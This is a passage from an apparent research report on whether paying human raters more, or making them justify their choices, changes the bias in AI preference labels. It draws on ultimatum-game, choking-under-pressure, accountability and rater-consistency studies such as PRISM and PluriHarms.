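### The price of rejecting an unfair offer

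In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject offers below 20 or 30 percent of the total. They may be making a mistake, perhaps by applying a habit from everyday life, where a reputation for toughness is useful. Or they may value fairness enough to give up money for it.

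Researchers had trouble testing how higher stakes affect responses to very low offers, because proposers rarely make them. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games* (2011), solved this by explaining to proposers why a responder who wants money should accept almost anything. They ran the game once with each of 458 people in eight villages in northeast India. The sum to divide was 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, equal to about 1.6 to 1,600 hours' pay. After the explanation, 88 percent of offers were below 30 percent of the total.

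*The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* (Karagözoğlu and Urhan, 2016) reports that, in part of the sample, responders rejected 46 percent of offers when the total was 20 rupees, 36 percent at 200, 20 percent at 2,000 and none at 20,000. In the whole sample, responders rejected only one of the 24 offers at the highest stakes.

These figures fit the idea that higher stakes remove errors. Vernon Smith and James Walker proposed in 1993 that thinking takes effort, so people do more of it when more money depends on the result, and their choices move towards those of a rational, self-interested person. On this view, the responders at 20 rupees hadn't thought their choices through.

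But the price of rejecting an offer also rose a thousandfold. Turning down 20 percent of 20 rupees costs a responder 4 rupees, or about 20 minutes' pay, while turning down 20 percent of 20,000 rupees costs 4,000 rupees, or about two months' pay. Suppose a responder would give up as much as 100 rupees to avoid rewarding an unfair proposer. This person rejects an offer of 4 or 40 rupees and accepts one of 400 or 4,000, without making a mistake or caring any less about fairness.

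The rejection rates can therefore serve as a demand curve for fairness. If every offer had been exactly 20 percent, they would mean that 46 percent of responders were willing to pay 4 rupees to punish unfairness, 36 percent were willing to pay 40, 20 percent were willing to pay 400, and nobody was willing to pay 4,000. Matthew Rabin's 1993 model of fairness also predicts that people will accept unfair offers once the stakes are high enough, because it limits the satisfaction they get from repaying unkindness but not the value they get from money.

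Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a Chinese study of 28 people in which higher stakes reduced rejections of unfair offers from people but not from computers. If higher stakes worked by clearing up confusion about the game, they should have reduced rejections of computers' offers too. This is some evidence for the price explanation, though the study was very small.

Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth's experiment in Slovakia suggests that learning also matters. In each of ten rounds, players divided a sum worth between 2.5 and 62.5 hours' wages. Inexperienced responders behaved much the same at all stakes, even though rejecting a low offer cost far more at the highest, but a difference appeared with practice. Over all ten rounds, responders rejected 25.6 percent of offers below half the sum at the lowest stakes and 13.6 percent at the highest. Higher stakes may have reduced rejections both by making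 it more expensive to reject unfair offers and by giving people a reason to learn, but the rejection rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Higher stakes don't reduce rejections in every experiment. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, used sums of up to three times an average participant's monthly spending in Indonesia and reported that responders were about as willing to reject a given percentage as before. Karagözoğlu and Urhan, working from the version published in 1999, report that acceptance rose with the stakes. The evidence for either reading is limited because proposers in the experiment offered 43 percent on average in the first round and mostly half in the second, which left responders few unfair offers to reject.

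Novakova and Flegr (2013), in *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, found that the smallest share people would accept fell as the sum rose from about $1 to $10,000. They still concluded that people put a very high price on fairness and probably can't be paid to give it up completely. The choices are compatible both with this conclusion, which treats rejection as something people value, and with Smith and Walker's hypothesis, which treats it as something people would avoid if they thought harder.

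### Generosity with real and imaginary money

The dictator game removes the responder's power to refuse. One player decides how much of a sum to give to the other. On average, players give about 28 percent, though more than a third give nothing.

*Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 comparisons of real stakes, covering 3,233 people. Higher stakes slightly reduced the share that dictators gave (d = 0.145) and had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (d = 0.017). The typical high-stakes dictator game involved only $20. Larger increases in stakes seemed to have larger effects, though the evidence for that trend is weak (p = 0.09). A line fitted to the results suggests a d of about 0.44 when the stakes rise a hundredfold.

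Even a clear fall in the share of money given wouldn't show that people had become less generous. A dictator who gives $3 out of $10 and $200 out of $1,000 has cut the share from 30 to 20 percent while giving far more money. Whether this person became less generous depends on whether we measure generosity by share or by amount, and we can't determine the right measure from the choices.

A proposer in an ultimatum game with more to divide has more reason to keep a large share, but also loses more if the responder refuses. Greater selfishness would lower the offer and greater caution would raise it, so an average change near zero could mean that neither motive changed, or that both did and the effects offset each other. Similarly, the influence of flattery on raters could stay constant at higher stakes because two changes cancelled out.

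Choices about imaginary money are often kinder or more principled than choices about real money. In one of the experiments that Karagözoğlu and Urhan review, proposers behaved more fairly when nobody would receive the money. In Cameron's study, imaginary money didn't change the offers, but responders were less willing to accept low ones. In another study, people said they would turn down anything under 10.5 percent of an imaginary million dollars, or $105,000, but they gave up no real money by saying so.

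Surveys that ask what people would pay for something have the same weakness, because people usually name a higher price when they know they won't have to pay it. Some may forget their other expenses, in which case a real payment would correct a mistake. Others may name a high figure to show support for something, such as protecting a wetland, or to please the person asking. Camerer and Hogarth likewise noted in their review that paying participants tends to move them away from choices that make them look good.

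Ordinary labelling resembles these surveys, because a rater who picks a demanding training plan never has to follow it. If raters had to follow the plans they chose, fewer would probably pick an ambitious one for show. Some would also worry about injury or boredom, as real prizes made people worry about ending up with $9. A developer who saw raters move to the easier plan couldn't tell from the labels which of these reasons explained the change.

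### Paying partisans for accurate answers

The clearest case of money making people more honest comes from political surveys, where the questions have right answers but people may have reasons for giving wrong ones. Pacific Standard's *Democrats and Republicans Are Full of It—and They Know It* describes a survey in which 80 percent of strong Republicans correctly said that unemployment had gone down, while Democrats were much further from the truth. The two groups may really have believed different things, or some respondents may have known the truth, or known that they didn't know it, and answered to cheer for their own side.

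*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) modelled a survey answer as a trade-off between the pleasure of cheering for one's party and the money earned for accuracy. Respondents lose no money by cheering in an unpaid survey. Paying for correct answers gives them a reason to report what they believe, and paying for "don't know" gives them a reason not to guess in their party's favour. In two experiments, small payments of these kinds sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that paying for accuracy also narrowed the partisan gap in answers about the economy.

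This is encouraging for the proposal. A small payment was enough to change the partisans' answers, whereas a month's income did little to reduce the Nairobi students' base-rate errors. The likely reason is that the partisans didn't need a new skill, only a reason to stop favoring their party in their answers. A rater who marks down an accurate answer about unemployment because it makes the other party look good might respond in the same way.

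However, the payments may not always have revealed sincere beliefs. A respondent who thinks the government falsifies its unemployment figures can still report the official number to collect the money. That respondent is predicting which answer will be scored as correct. On a factual question, this may not matter to a developer who wants labels that match the official figures. It matters much more if the question is whether a joke about a politician is acceptable, because the "correct" answer would then reflect the political views of whoever chose it.

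### Effects that payment hardly changes

Besides the endowment effect, the gap between owners' and buyers' prices, Yechiam lists two patterns that payment doesn't seem to reduce. One is delay discounting, or valuing a reward less because it comes later. The other is overweighting small probabilities, such as treating a 1-in-1,000 chance as much more likely than it is. The evidence mostly compares paid with unpaid choices, so it doesn't rule out some effect from very large sums.

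Hal Arkes, a psychologist whose classification of biases Yechiam uses, suggests why effort might not help. Some biases come from shortcuts, such as accepting the first answer that comes to mind, and people can overcome these by checking. Others come from the way people turn quantities such as time and probability into feelings. Someone can think for an hour about a 1-in-1,000 chance and still feel it is larger than it is.

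If a developer counted any pattern that persists when people are paid for their choices as a real preference, all three would qualify. That seems reasonable for at least some delay discounting, since many people want things sooner and would say so on reflection. The endowment effect is harder to accept as a real preference. As Holt and Laury point out, people put a high selling price on a gamble they own and a low buying price on one they don't, which implies that they like risk when selling and dislike it when buying. Paying them to take both decisions seriously wouldn't show which price reflects what the gamble is worth to them. Overweighting a small chance might be a misjudgement, or it might partly reflect the pleasure of hoping for an unlikely prize.

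In delay discounting, too, a bias appeared when the choice was sure to count. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) asked workers to divide a batch of tedious tasks, counting the zeros in strings of 16 digits, between a Wednesday and the Wednesday after. A worker who postponed nothing had 360 extra tasks to do on the first day. Workers chose a split on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, when the work was about to start. A worker with present bias, an extra preference for avoiding effort right now, would postpone more on the Wednesday than they had planned on the Monday.

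Some workers knew that each of their ten decisions had a 10 percent chance of counting. They showed no present bias, with an estimated factor of 1.009, where 1 means no bias. Others knew on the Wednesday that the split they were about to choose would certainly count. Their factor was 0.581, so they gave future effort only 58 percent of the weight they gave to effort that day. A meta-analysis that Reddinger cites puts the average factor for such tasks between 0.90 and 0.99, so this bias is much stronger than usual. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figure.

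An earlier study with imaginary money supports the same conclusion. When payment was certain, 82 percent of people preferred $50 at once to $55 in four weeks. When each prize had a 50 percent chance of arriving, 39 percent preferred the $50.

A temptation can therefore show up only when a choice has real consequences. If a worker would stand by the Monday plan on reflection, then the postponement on Wednesday is the bias, by this report's definition. But the worker had the most at stake on Wednesday, so a developer who trusted that choice over the others would record the temptation as the worker's real preference.

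### How consequences can break the stability assumption

None of these experiments shows that money changed people's basic tastes. A fixed attitude to risk fits the choices between gambles, and a fixed willingness to pay for fairness could explain the falling rejection rates. But the stability assumption also requires the difference in real value between the two options to stay the same, and in these experiments the stakes were part of the options, so raising them could change that difference.

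The same thing could happen with a flattering AI answer. Suppose a rater chooses between two training plans. One comes with warm praise, which the rater enjoys once, while reading, and really values at 1 unit. The other works slightly better, which is worth an extra 0.1 units for each day the rater follows it. If the rater has to follow the chosen plan for one day, the praise is worth more, at 1 unit compared with 0.1. If they have to follow it for thirty days, the better plan's advantage grows to 3 units and outweighs the praise. Praise then has less influence relative to usefulness, just as a bias would, although the rater values it exactly as much as before.

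Comparing praise with several other features could show whether higher stakes reduce raters' bias toward praise or make usefulness matter more to them. If usefulness matters more, praise would lose weight relative to usefulness, which matters every day, but not relative to a feature raters enjoy only while reading, such as a pleasant layout. If praise lost weight relative to both, lower bias would be a better explanation. For many answers, though, it may be hard to find a feature whose value doesn't grow with the stakes.

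A bonus avoids this problem because it doesn't make either plan more useful. But when the choice is a matter of taste, a bonus can only reward raters for agreeing with somebody's opinion.

### Accuracy, tone and moral acceptability

Ratings of factual accuracy are the least vulnerable. A rater's pay doesn't change whether a claim is true, such as the claim that people use only 10 percent of their brains, and the partisan experiments suggest that a bonus can reduce deliberate misreporting as well as carelessness. The main danger is that the answer key is wrong, or that raters think it is, because they then have a reason to repeat its mistakes.

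Ratings of tone are more vulnerable. A rater might enjoy a condolence letter with a gentle joke in it but choose a plainer one if they had to send it to their own aunt. They would then have to consider the risk of hurting her, and a conventional letter is like the safe gamble. The rater may be right in both cases, because choosing a letter to read is different from choosing one to send. If developers treated the plainer choice as the rater's true preference, they could train an AI system to write cautious, bland answers even for people who would have liked the joke.

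Judgments of moral acceptability are probably the most vulnerable, because people often show that they hold a moral view by giving something up for it. Suppose a rater thinks an AI system shouldn't help a landlord word a misleading advertisement, and expects the person checking the labels to disagree. At flat pay, objecting costs the rater nothing, but if agreeing with the checker earns a $50 bonus, it costs $50. Some raters will drop the objection, as the villagers stopped rejecting unfair offers, and that wouldn't show they were wrong about the advertisement. Reputational stakes could have the opposite effect. A rater who has to defend the label in front of colleagues may condemn the advertisement more strongly than they would in private, because condemning it now earns approval.

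A single label for the better answer can combine all of these judgements. A rater may prefer one answer because it is more accurate, kinder and less morally doubtful, and higher stakes can affect each reason differently. Developers could avoid some of the confusion by asking about accuracy separately and attaching a bonus only to that question. They would still need another way to find out which influences on their judgements of tone and morality raters would disown.

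## When higher stakes make judgement worse

Higher stakes can make people worse at tasks they do well for less money. The proposal treats high-stakes labels as the more careful ones, so errors caused by pressure could be mistaken for part of the rater's real preference. How serious this problem is depends on how pressure affects people and whether it makes them worse at labelling.

### How pressure adds errors

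*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2005) starts from the Yerkes–Dodson law of 1908. In the original experiment, mice had to learn which areas of a cage would give them an electric shock, and they did so fastest when the shocks were moderate. Applied to people, the law holds that performance is best at a moderate level of arousal and worse above or below that level. One reason is that strong arousal narrows attention. A rater with a large bonus at stake might check every date in a condolence letter but fail to notice that the letter is cold.

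Pressure also makes people monitor themselves, which disrupts skills that practice has made automatic. Ariely and colleagues cite a study in which elite Australian basketball players shot free throws worse in games than in training. An experienced rater who normally notices at once that a sentence is patronising may become less sure after rereading it six times.

Extra effort can also do harm if the rater is applying a mistaken rule. A rater who takes length as a sign of thoroughness may respond to a bonus by comparing lengths more carefully. The rater then picks the worse answer more often, as in the earlier example where β rose and the bias stayed the same.

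Finally, payment can weaken intrinsic motivation, people's willingness to do a task for its own sake. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes an experiment in which Edward Deci had students play with a puzzle in three sessions. He paid some of them for solutions in the second session only. In the third, those students spent less time on the puzzle than students he had never paid. A rater who loses interest probably guesses more often, which adds noise rather than bias.

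### Bonuses worth months of spending

Ariely and colleagues tested very large bonuses on 87 people in a rural Indian town. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, which played six games for up to 4, 40 or 400 rupees per game. A "very good" score earned the full amount, a "good" score half, and anything lower nothing. Someone in the top group who scored "very good" in every game would have earned 2,400 rupees, nearly five months of average rural spending.

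The table shows average earnings as a percentage of the most that people could have earned:

| Game | What players had to do | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | Fit nine quarter circles into a frame | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Simon | Repeat a sequence of coloured lights | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Recall | Repeat the last three digits of a list that stops without warning | 54% | 55% | 40% |
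| Labyrinth | Steer a ball past holes by tilting a board | 43% | 27% | 16% |
| Dart Ball | Throw balls at a target | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Roll-Up | Drop a ball into a distant slot by moving two rods | 23% | 22% | 10% |
| All six | | 35% | 37% | 20% |

Multiplying the bonus by ten made little difference overall, but multiplying it by a hundred roughly halved the share of the maximum that people earned. With the largest bonus, performance fell even in Simon and Recall, the two concentration games, although the researchers had expected that bonus to harm creativity and motor skills but not concentration.

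The evidence for any single game is weaker. Each group had only about 29 people, and the drop in earnings at the highest bonus was statistically significant in three of the six games (Packing Quarters, Simon and Labyrinth). The payment thresholds also make some drops look larger than they were. In the recall game, between the smallest and largest bonus, the average number of correct attempts fell only from 4.9 to 4.6 out of 14, while the share of people with a "very good" score fell from 43 to 21 percent.

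In a second experiment, 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did two four-minute tasks, each once for up to $30 and once for up to $300. The larger bonus improved their performance when they only had to press two keys alternately, but worsened it when they had to search a grid for two numbers that added up to 10. Labelling is more like the second task, because a rater has to search two answers for the things that matter and can't do this just by working faster.

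Other researchers haven't always been able to make people choke. FORRT's *Choking Under Social Pressure*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2020 by Floyd and Woo, who followed up research on loneliness and people's ability to pick up social cues. In a larger and more varied sample, loneliness still made a difference, but the choking effect did not appear. In another pair of experiments, researchers tried to induce choking online, where much labelling takes place. Offering bonuses and pretending to record participants didn't produce the expected drop in novices' modular arithmetic or golf putting. Choking also can't be the usual response to higher pay, since the meta-analysis by Cala and colleagues found a slightly positive average effect.

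### Why the Nairobi students did not choke

A bonus worth a month's income didn't significantly reduce accuracy on any of the Nairobi tasks. Enke and colleagues point out that they studied reasoning problems, while the Indian experiment tested creativity, memory and motor skills. Trembling hands can hurt performance on a motor task, but they don't prevent someone from solving a reasoning problem.

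Time pressure also differed. The Nairobi students had up to 100 minutes for a session of about an hour, and none used all of it. A student who panicked could calm down and start again. In India, players had four minutes to pack the quarter circles and between 10 and 20 attempts at each of the other games. They had to perform well within those limits to earn anything.

Performance also had little room to fall on the two abstract Nairobi tasks. Few students got them right with the small bonus, and slightly fewer did with the large one, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the larger bonus did some harm.

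The participants and the sums also differed. The Nairobi participants attended Kenya's most prestigious public university, while the Indian participants had on average fewer than six years of schooling and could win a larger total relative to what people around them spent. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so we don't know which matters most. A rater who compares two answers at their own pace is more like the Nairobi students, while one with a countdown on the screen and a penalty for each mistake is closer to the Indian players.

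### Small payments that did worse than none

Very small bonuses can also lower performance. Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 50 questions from a test like those used for university admission. Everyone received 60 shekels for coming. One group could earn nothing more, and the others earned a tenth of a shekel (about 3 US cents), 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each right answer. Students averaged 28.4 correct answers without a bonus, 23.1 with the smallest bonus, 34.7 with 1 shekel and 34.1 with 3 shekels.

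Much of the drop came from students who barely tried. Eight of the 40 students with the smallest bonus got no answers right, compared with four of the 40 without a bonus. Among students with at least 16 right answers, the average was 30.7 with the smallest bonus and 33.1 without one, a difference that chance could explain. Even in the full sample, the evidence that students did worse with the smallest bonus than with none is fairly weak (p = 0.09).

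A similar pattern appeared when pairs of high-school students collected donations door to door. Pairs without a commission collected 239 shekels on average, those promised 1 percent collected 154, and those promised 10 percent collected 219. Gneezy and Rustichini think that any mention of payment turns the task into a job, and people then judge whether the job pays enough. Few people anticipate this. When other students stood to profit from a test-taker's right answers, 46 out of 53 gave up part of their own earnings to pay the test-taker the tenth of a shekel.

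In *How financial incentives and cognitive abilities affect task performance in laboratory settings*, Rydval and Ortmann reanalysed the Haifa scores and described some of the lowest as an "outright refusal to perform". They found that scores varied far more within each group than between groups. Among students with either of the two larger bonuses, scores ranged from 16 to 50, a spread they attribute mainly to ability.

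The drop didn't recur when Rustichini ran a similar experiment with a different test. In *Work for Image and Work for Pay*, Dessí and Rustichini (2011) gave 278 students in Toulouse 27 picture puzzles from an intelligence test. Students paid a flat 15 euros solved 18.0 on average, and those who also earned 1 cent per right answer solved 18.2. Students who earned a euro per right answer and no flat fee spent longer on the puzzles and solved 19.4, which was not significantly more.

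Dessí and Rustichini suspect that the students were curious about their own intelligence and needed no other reason to try. When 81 of them later took a second test, with the differences in pay made obvious, higher pay did raise scores, mostly among those who had done well the first time. Raters who have already judged two hundred pairs that day are unlikely to be as curious. They may guess more with a token bonus than with flat pay, and guessing can distort the ratio of a cue's influence to a reference feature's, so a developer could mistake the raters' irritation for a change in their bias.

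### Having to justify a judgement

Reputational stakes can worsen performance even when pay stays the same. In Ariely and colleagues' third experiment, 39 students in Chicago solved anagrams for 33 cents each, in sets of three with a minute per set. They solved an average of 1.16 per set when they worked unobserved and 0.67 when they stood in front of the group.

Explaining a judgement afterwards is less like performing, and expecting to do it can improve the judgement. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that people who expected to justify their verdict in a legal case remembered the evidence better and did not give extra weight to what they had read first. A rater who favours the first answer on the screen might benefit in the same way.

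But accountability, as psychologists call the expectation of having to justify oneself, doesn't always help. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when it reduces biases, when it has no effect and when it strengthens them. Gordon, Rozelle and Baxter found that accountability increased age stereotyping in judgements of job applicants. Tetlock and Boettger found that it strengthened the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. People who want to seem thorough may feel they should use every detail they have. For the same reason, a rater who expects to explain a label might give more credit to padding in a long answer.

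The effect of having to justify a judgement depends largely on whether people know what their audience thinks. If they do, the easiest way to avoid criticism is to agree with the audience. Otherwise, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, which encourages them to examine their own reasoning. Suppose a rater chooses between two condolence letters and has to justify the choice to a supervisor. If the rater knows that the supervisor likes warm letters, they can pick the warmer one with little thought, and the label reflects the supervisor's taste. A rater who doesn't know the supervisor's taste has to find reasons that would convince people with different tastes.

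In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added two more conditions, that people respect the audience and that they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. They therefore need to know in advance that they will have to explain themselves, because a rater who learns this only after choosing a label has a reason to defend it instead of reconsidering it. Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't meet these conditions and don't improve judgement.

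It may also matter whether people answer for how they decided (process accountability) or for how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) notes that researchers tend to favour process accountability, because they worry that outcome accountability makes people too anxious to perform well. Asking raters for their reasons is process accountability, while fining them for each label an expert disagrees with is outcome accountability.

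A developer could satisfy most of these conditions at the start of a project by telling raters beforehand that an experienced reviewer will ask for their reasons, and by keeping the reviewer's opinions private. This would be difficult to keep up for months, because raters learn what the reviewer likes from every correction, and written guidelines reveal some of the developer's views on the first day. A review process that makes raters more self-critical at first could therefore make them conform later.

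### A proposed audit of raters under strain

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, discuss a different source of pressure, the strain of working conditions and distressing material. They suggest that sustained strain may lead raters to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately, validate the user's feelings without reservation, and delay practical advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, the shift wouldn't average out.

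They calculate how a modest effect could enter the training data. Suppose strain affects 20 percent of labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those labels. The overall chance then rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 percentage points. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a rise from 50 to 53 percent adds 0.12 to the difference between the two answers' scores. In the idealised description of training given earlier, with a push of t = 10, this shift would more than triple the odds of the comforting answer.

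Raters who share an employer and a schedule may also make similar choices, so a developer learns less from them. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are about as informative as those of 48 independent raters. This correlation wouldn't change the 3-point shift, but it would make it harder to measure.

All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk haven't measured strain in any raters or shown that it changes any labels. The evidence they cite for strain comes mainly from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. They suggest that strain could affect preference labels if the same people do both jobs, or if raters compare answers about abuse or self-harm.

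They make five predictions. The most direct is that the more distressing material raters have seen, the more they prefer validating answers. Only companies that hold raters' work records can test this. The other four predictions are about the trained AI systems. One is that these systems should be especially comforting when users are in distress but not when they ask for facts. Outsiders could look for that pattern, but a company could also have produced it by design.

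The planned pilot study doesn't involve raters either. It would put 200 prompts to three versions of an open AI model, saved at successive stages of training, and check whether software can measure the comforting style reliably. An AI system, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for some of this model's training, so even a clear result wouldn't show what strain does to people. A developer could learn more from its own records by checking whether raters' labels drift over a shift or after a run of disturbing prompts. If the labels stay stable once the developer allows for changes in topic, model version and instructions, the hypothesis becomes less likely.

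### How anxiety could pass for a change in preference

If anxiety only made raters less reliable, it would lower β and leave the ratios between features unchanged. Narrowed attention is harder to deal with because it affects some features more than others.

Suppose raters really value warmth, with a weight of 0.6 compared with 1 for following the user's request. A heavy penalty for factual mistakes makes them focus so much on finding errors that they notice tone only half as well. Warmth's weight falls to 0.3, just as it would if half its influence had been a bias that more careful thought removed. The developer would then train the AI system to be colder than the raters want.

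The developer could also make the opposite mistake and treat a bias as a real preference. When the stakes are higher, anxious raters might rely more on whatever is easiest to see, such as length or headings. The developer would then conclude that people want longer answers with more headings.

Other features of the answers can help to distinguish these cases. Raters who are overcoming a bias towards flattery have no reason to care less about graceful wording or a pleasant layout, whereas if their attention has narrowed, those features should lose influence along with the flattery. The developer could also occasionally ask raters about something that doesn't affect the bonus, such as whether the letter mentioned the dead person by name. Raters who can answer at ordinary stakes but not at high stakes have probably stopped noticing such things.

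Pairs with a known right answer give a more direct test if some of them are easy. If raters who got easy pairs right at ordinary stakes start getting them wrong at high stakes, neither extra care nor a change in taste explains it well. A good chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 percent requires about 200 independent labels at each level of stakes. But a test with factual pairs can miss the problem in the condolence letter, because raters who concentrate on facts may get more of these pairs right while overlooking the tone.

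Time on task is hard to interpret without data on accuracy, because careful and anxious raters may both slow down. Careful raters become more accurate, while raters too tense to concentrate gather evidence less efficiently and become less accurate. Anxious raters might also rush, which looks much like giving up.

Developers can separate anxiety from boredom by asking raters how tense they felt after each batch. Some raters will hide their stress from the people who pay them, and others will feel tense but judge just as well, so these reports are useful mainly alongside the other measurements:

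| What higher stakes did | Time per pair | Accuracy on known-answer pairs | Reported tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made raters more careful | Longer | Higher, if they know how to judge | Little change, or somewhat higher |
| Made them apply a wrong rule more strictly | Longer | Lower only where the rule misleads | Little change |
| Made them anxious | Longer, or shorter if they rush | Lower, even on easy pairs | Higher |
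| Insulted them with a tiny bonus | Shorter | Closer to chance | Little change, but more boredom or annoyance |
| Changed what they wanted from an answer | Could go either way | Little change | Little change |

A developer should also test at least three levels of stakes. In India, people did about as well with the middle bonus as with the smallest, and did worse only with the largest. If flattery influences raters less when the bonus first rises, then more again when the bonus becomes enormous, anxiety is a likely reason for the reversal, especially if accuracy on easy pairs drops at the same point.

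## Whether raters of AI answers have settled preferences

Raising the stakes can only reveal a preference the rater already has. Some raters may have no view about which of two condolence letters is better until somebody asks them. Their labels at ordinary and high stakes could then differ because they made up their minds twice under different conditions, not because higher stakes removed a bias.

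Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on some sixty years of survey research. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse found that for many people and many policy issues, earlier answers had almost no correlation with later ones.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues use the term "non-attitude" for a response from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. Their clearest example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI answers on a 100-point scale. One rater saw an AI system respond to "Hello" three times with the same polite greeting and offer of help, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. A developer can look for non-attitudes by showing raters the same item again later.

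A constructed preference is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Another PRISM rater scored the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 and 54. The answer seems balanced if the rater is thinking about fairness and evasive if the rater is thinking about usefulness. Researchers can test for a constructed preference by rewording the item without changing its meaning and seeing whether the response changes.

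A measurement artefact comes from the task rather than from the rater's opinion. One rater gave an answer that merely repeated the user's question a 47 on one occasion and a 1 on another, probably because the rater hadn't read it the first time or had misunderstood the scale. Illogical scores on obvious cases can expose such errors. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative is harder to catch, because that rater will misread the question the same way every time. The developer would have to interview raters or check whether particular items work differently for different groups of raters.

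A genuine preference stays much the same when the person sees the item again or sees it reworded. It also predicts what the person does and fits their related views.

A rater's response can pass these tests and still be a bias, since a rater who is swayed by flattery every time is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary for a valid preference but not sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on how noisy the labels are, because a rater with a weak preference can also give contradictory labels.

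### What repeated judgements show

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer, from the same AI system, to the same question. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. These figures don't show how common each kind is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also classified each case partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, which helps explain why they classified all 18 inconsistencies over greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes.

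A score can also change without any change in preference. A rater who scores every answer 20 points higher after lunch would still choose the same answers in a comparison.

Repeated choices are closer to ordinary preference labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, and ten of them judged some pairs again three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68 percent of the 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 74 percent when they had first called the answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better.

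Those numbers have at least two explanations. If each person had a moderate preference on every pair and acted on it 80 percent of the time, they would repeat their choice 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They would also do so if they had a completely firm preference on 36 percent of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. Both calculations ignore ties, which the researchers allowed.

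A third judgement of each pair wouldn't distinguish the two cases, since people would choose the same answer all three times on 52 percent of pairs in both. With four judgements, they would split two against two on 15 percent of pairs in the first case and 24 percent in the second. A developer who repeats each pair only once, as most would to save money, can't tell a weak preference from no preference.

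### Similar requests, different scores

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate each of 150 requests to an AI system for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of these requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, one person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns.

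Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains this, because these raters had passed attention checks and treated clear cases sensibly. However, the difference in wording may have carried some meaning. The first reactor request got an average rating of 80 and the second 65, and a reasonable person might think that maximising power sounds more like an engineer's aim. Only three pairs were treated as equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgement.

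In four other pairs, one request should have been worse than the other. People rated the apparently milder request more than 15 points higher in 7.9 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. It is hard to think of a moral view that would produce those scores, but the rater may have read the scale backwards.

### How removing inconsistent raters changed the verdict

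The earlier finding that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests uses a different measure of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as child harm or privacy. For each theme, they divided the variance of a rater's scores by the variance expected from the same number of requests drawn at random from all those the rater had scored. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. The researchers treated this as evidence of stable preferences, and a higher ratio as evidence of weak or unstable ones.

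But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues designed theirs to differ by having an AI model write eleven versions of each original request, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and selecting from the results. Suppose five requests about child safety range from a parent asking about warning signs to a predator asking for help. One rater reacts to the topic and gives scores of 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95. Another considers what each request would lead to and gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The variances are 6 and 800. If random sets of each rater's scores also have a variance of 800, the ratios are about 0.01 and 1, so the method counts the second rater as inconsistent for distinguishing between benign and harmful requests.

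This could help explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be permissive. But strict raters may simply rate whole topics as harmful, and scores near the top of a scale can't vary much.

To see how this affected verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters, with 50 as the threshold for harm. They drew some panels from all the raters, some from the more consistent half and some from the less consistent half. According to an appendix, the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests and the less consistent half on 11. The headline figure of 18.6 percent may combine the two counts, since 28 of 150 is just under 18.7 percent and 17 alone is only 11 percent.

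The verdicts were also unusually easy to change. Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64 percent of their requests from the middle three of eleven harm levels, where people disagree most.

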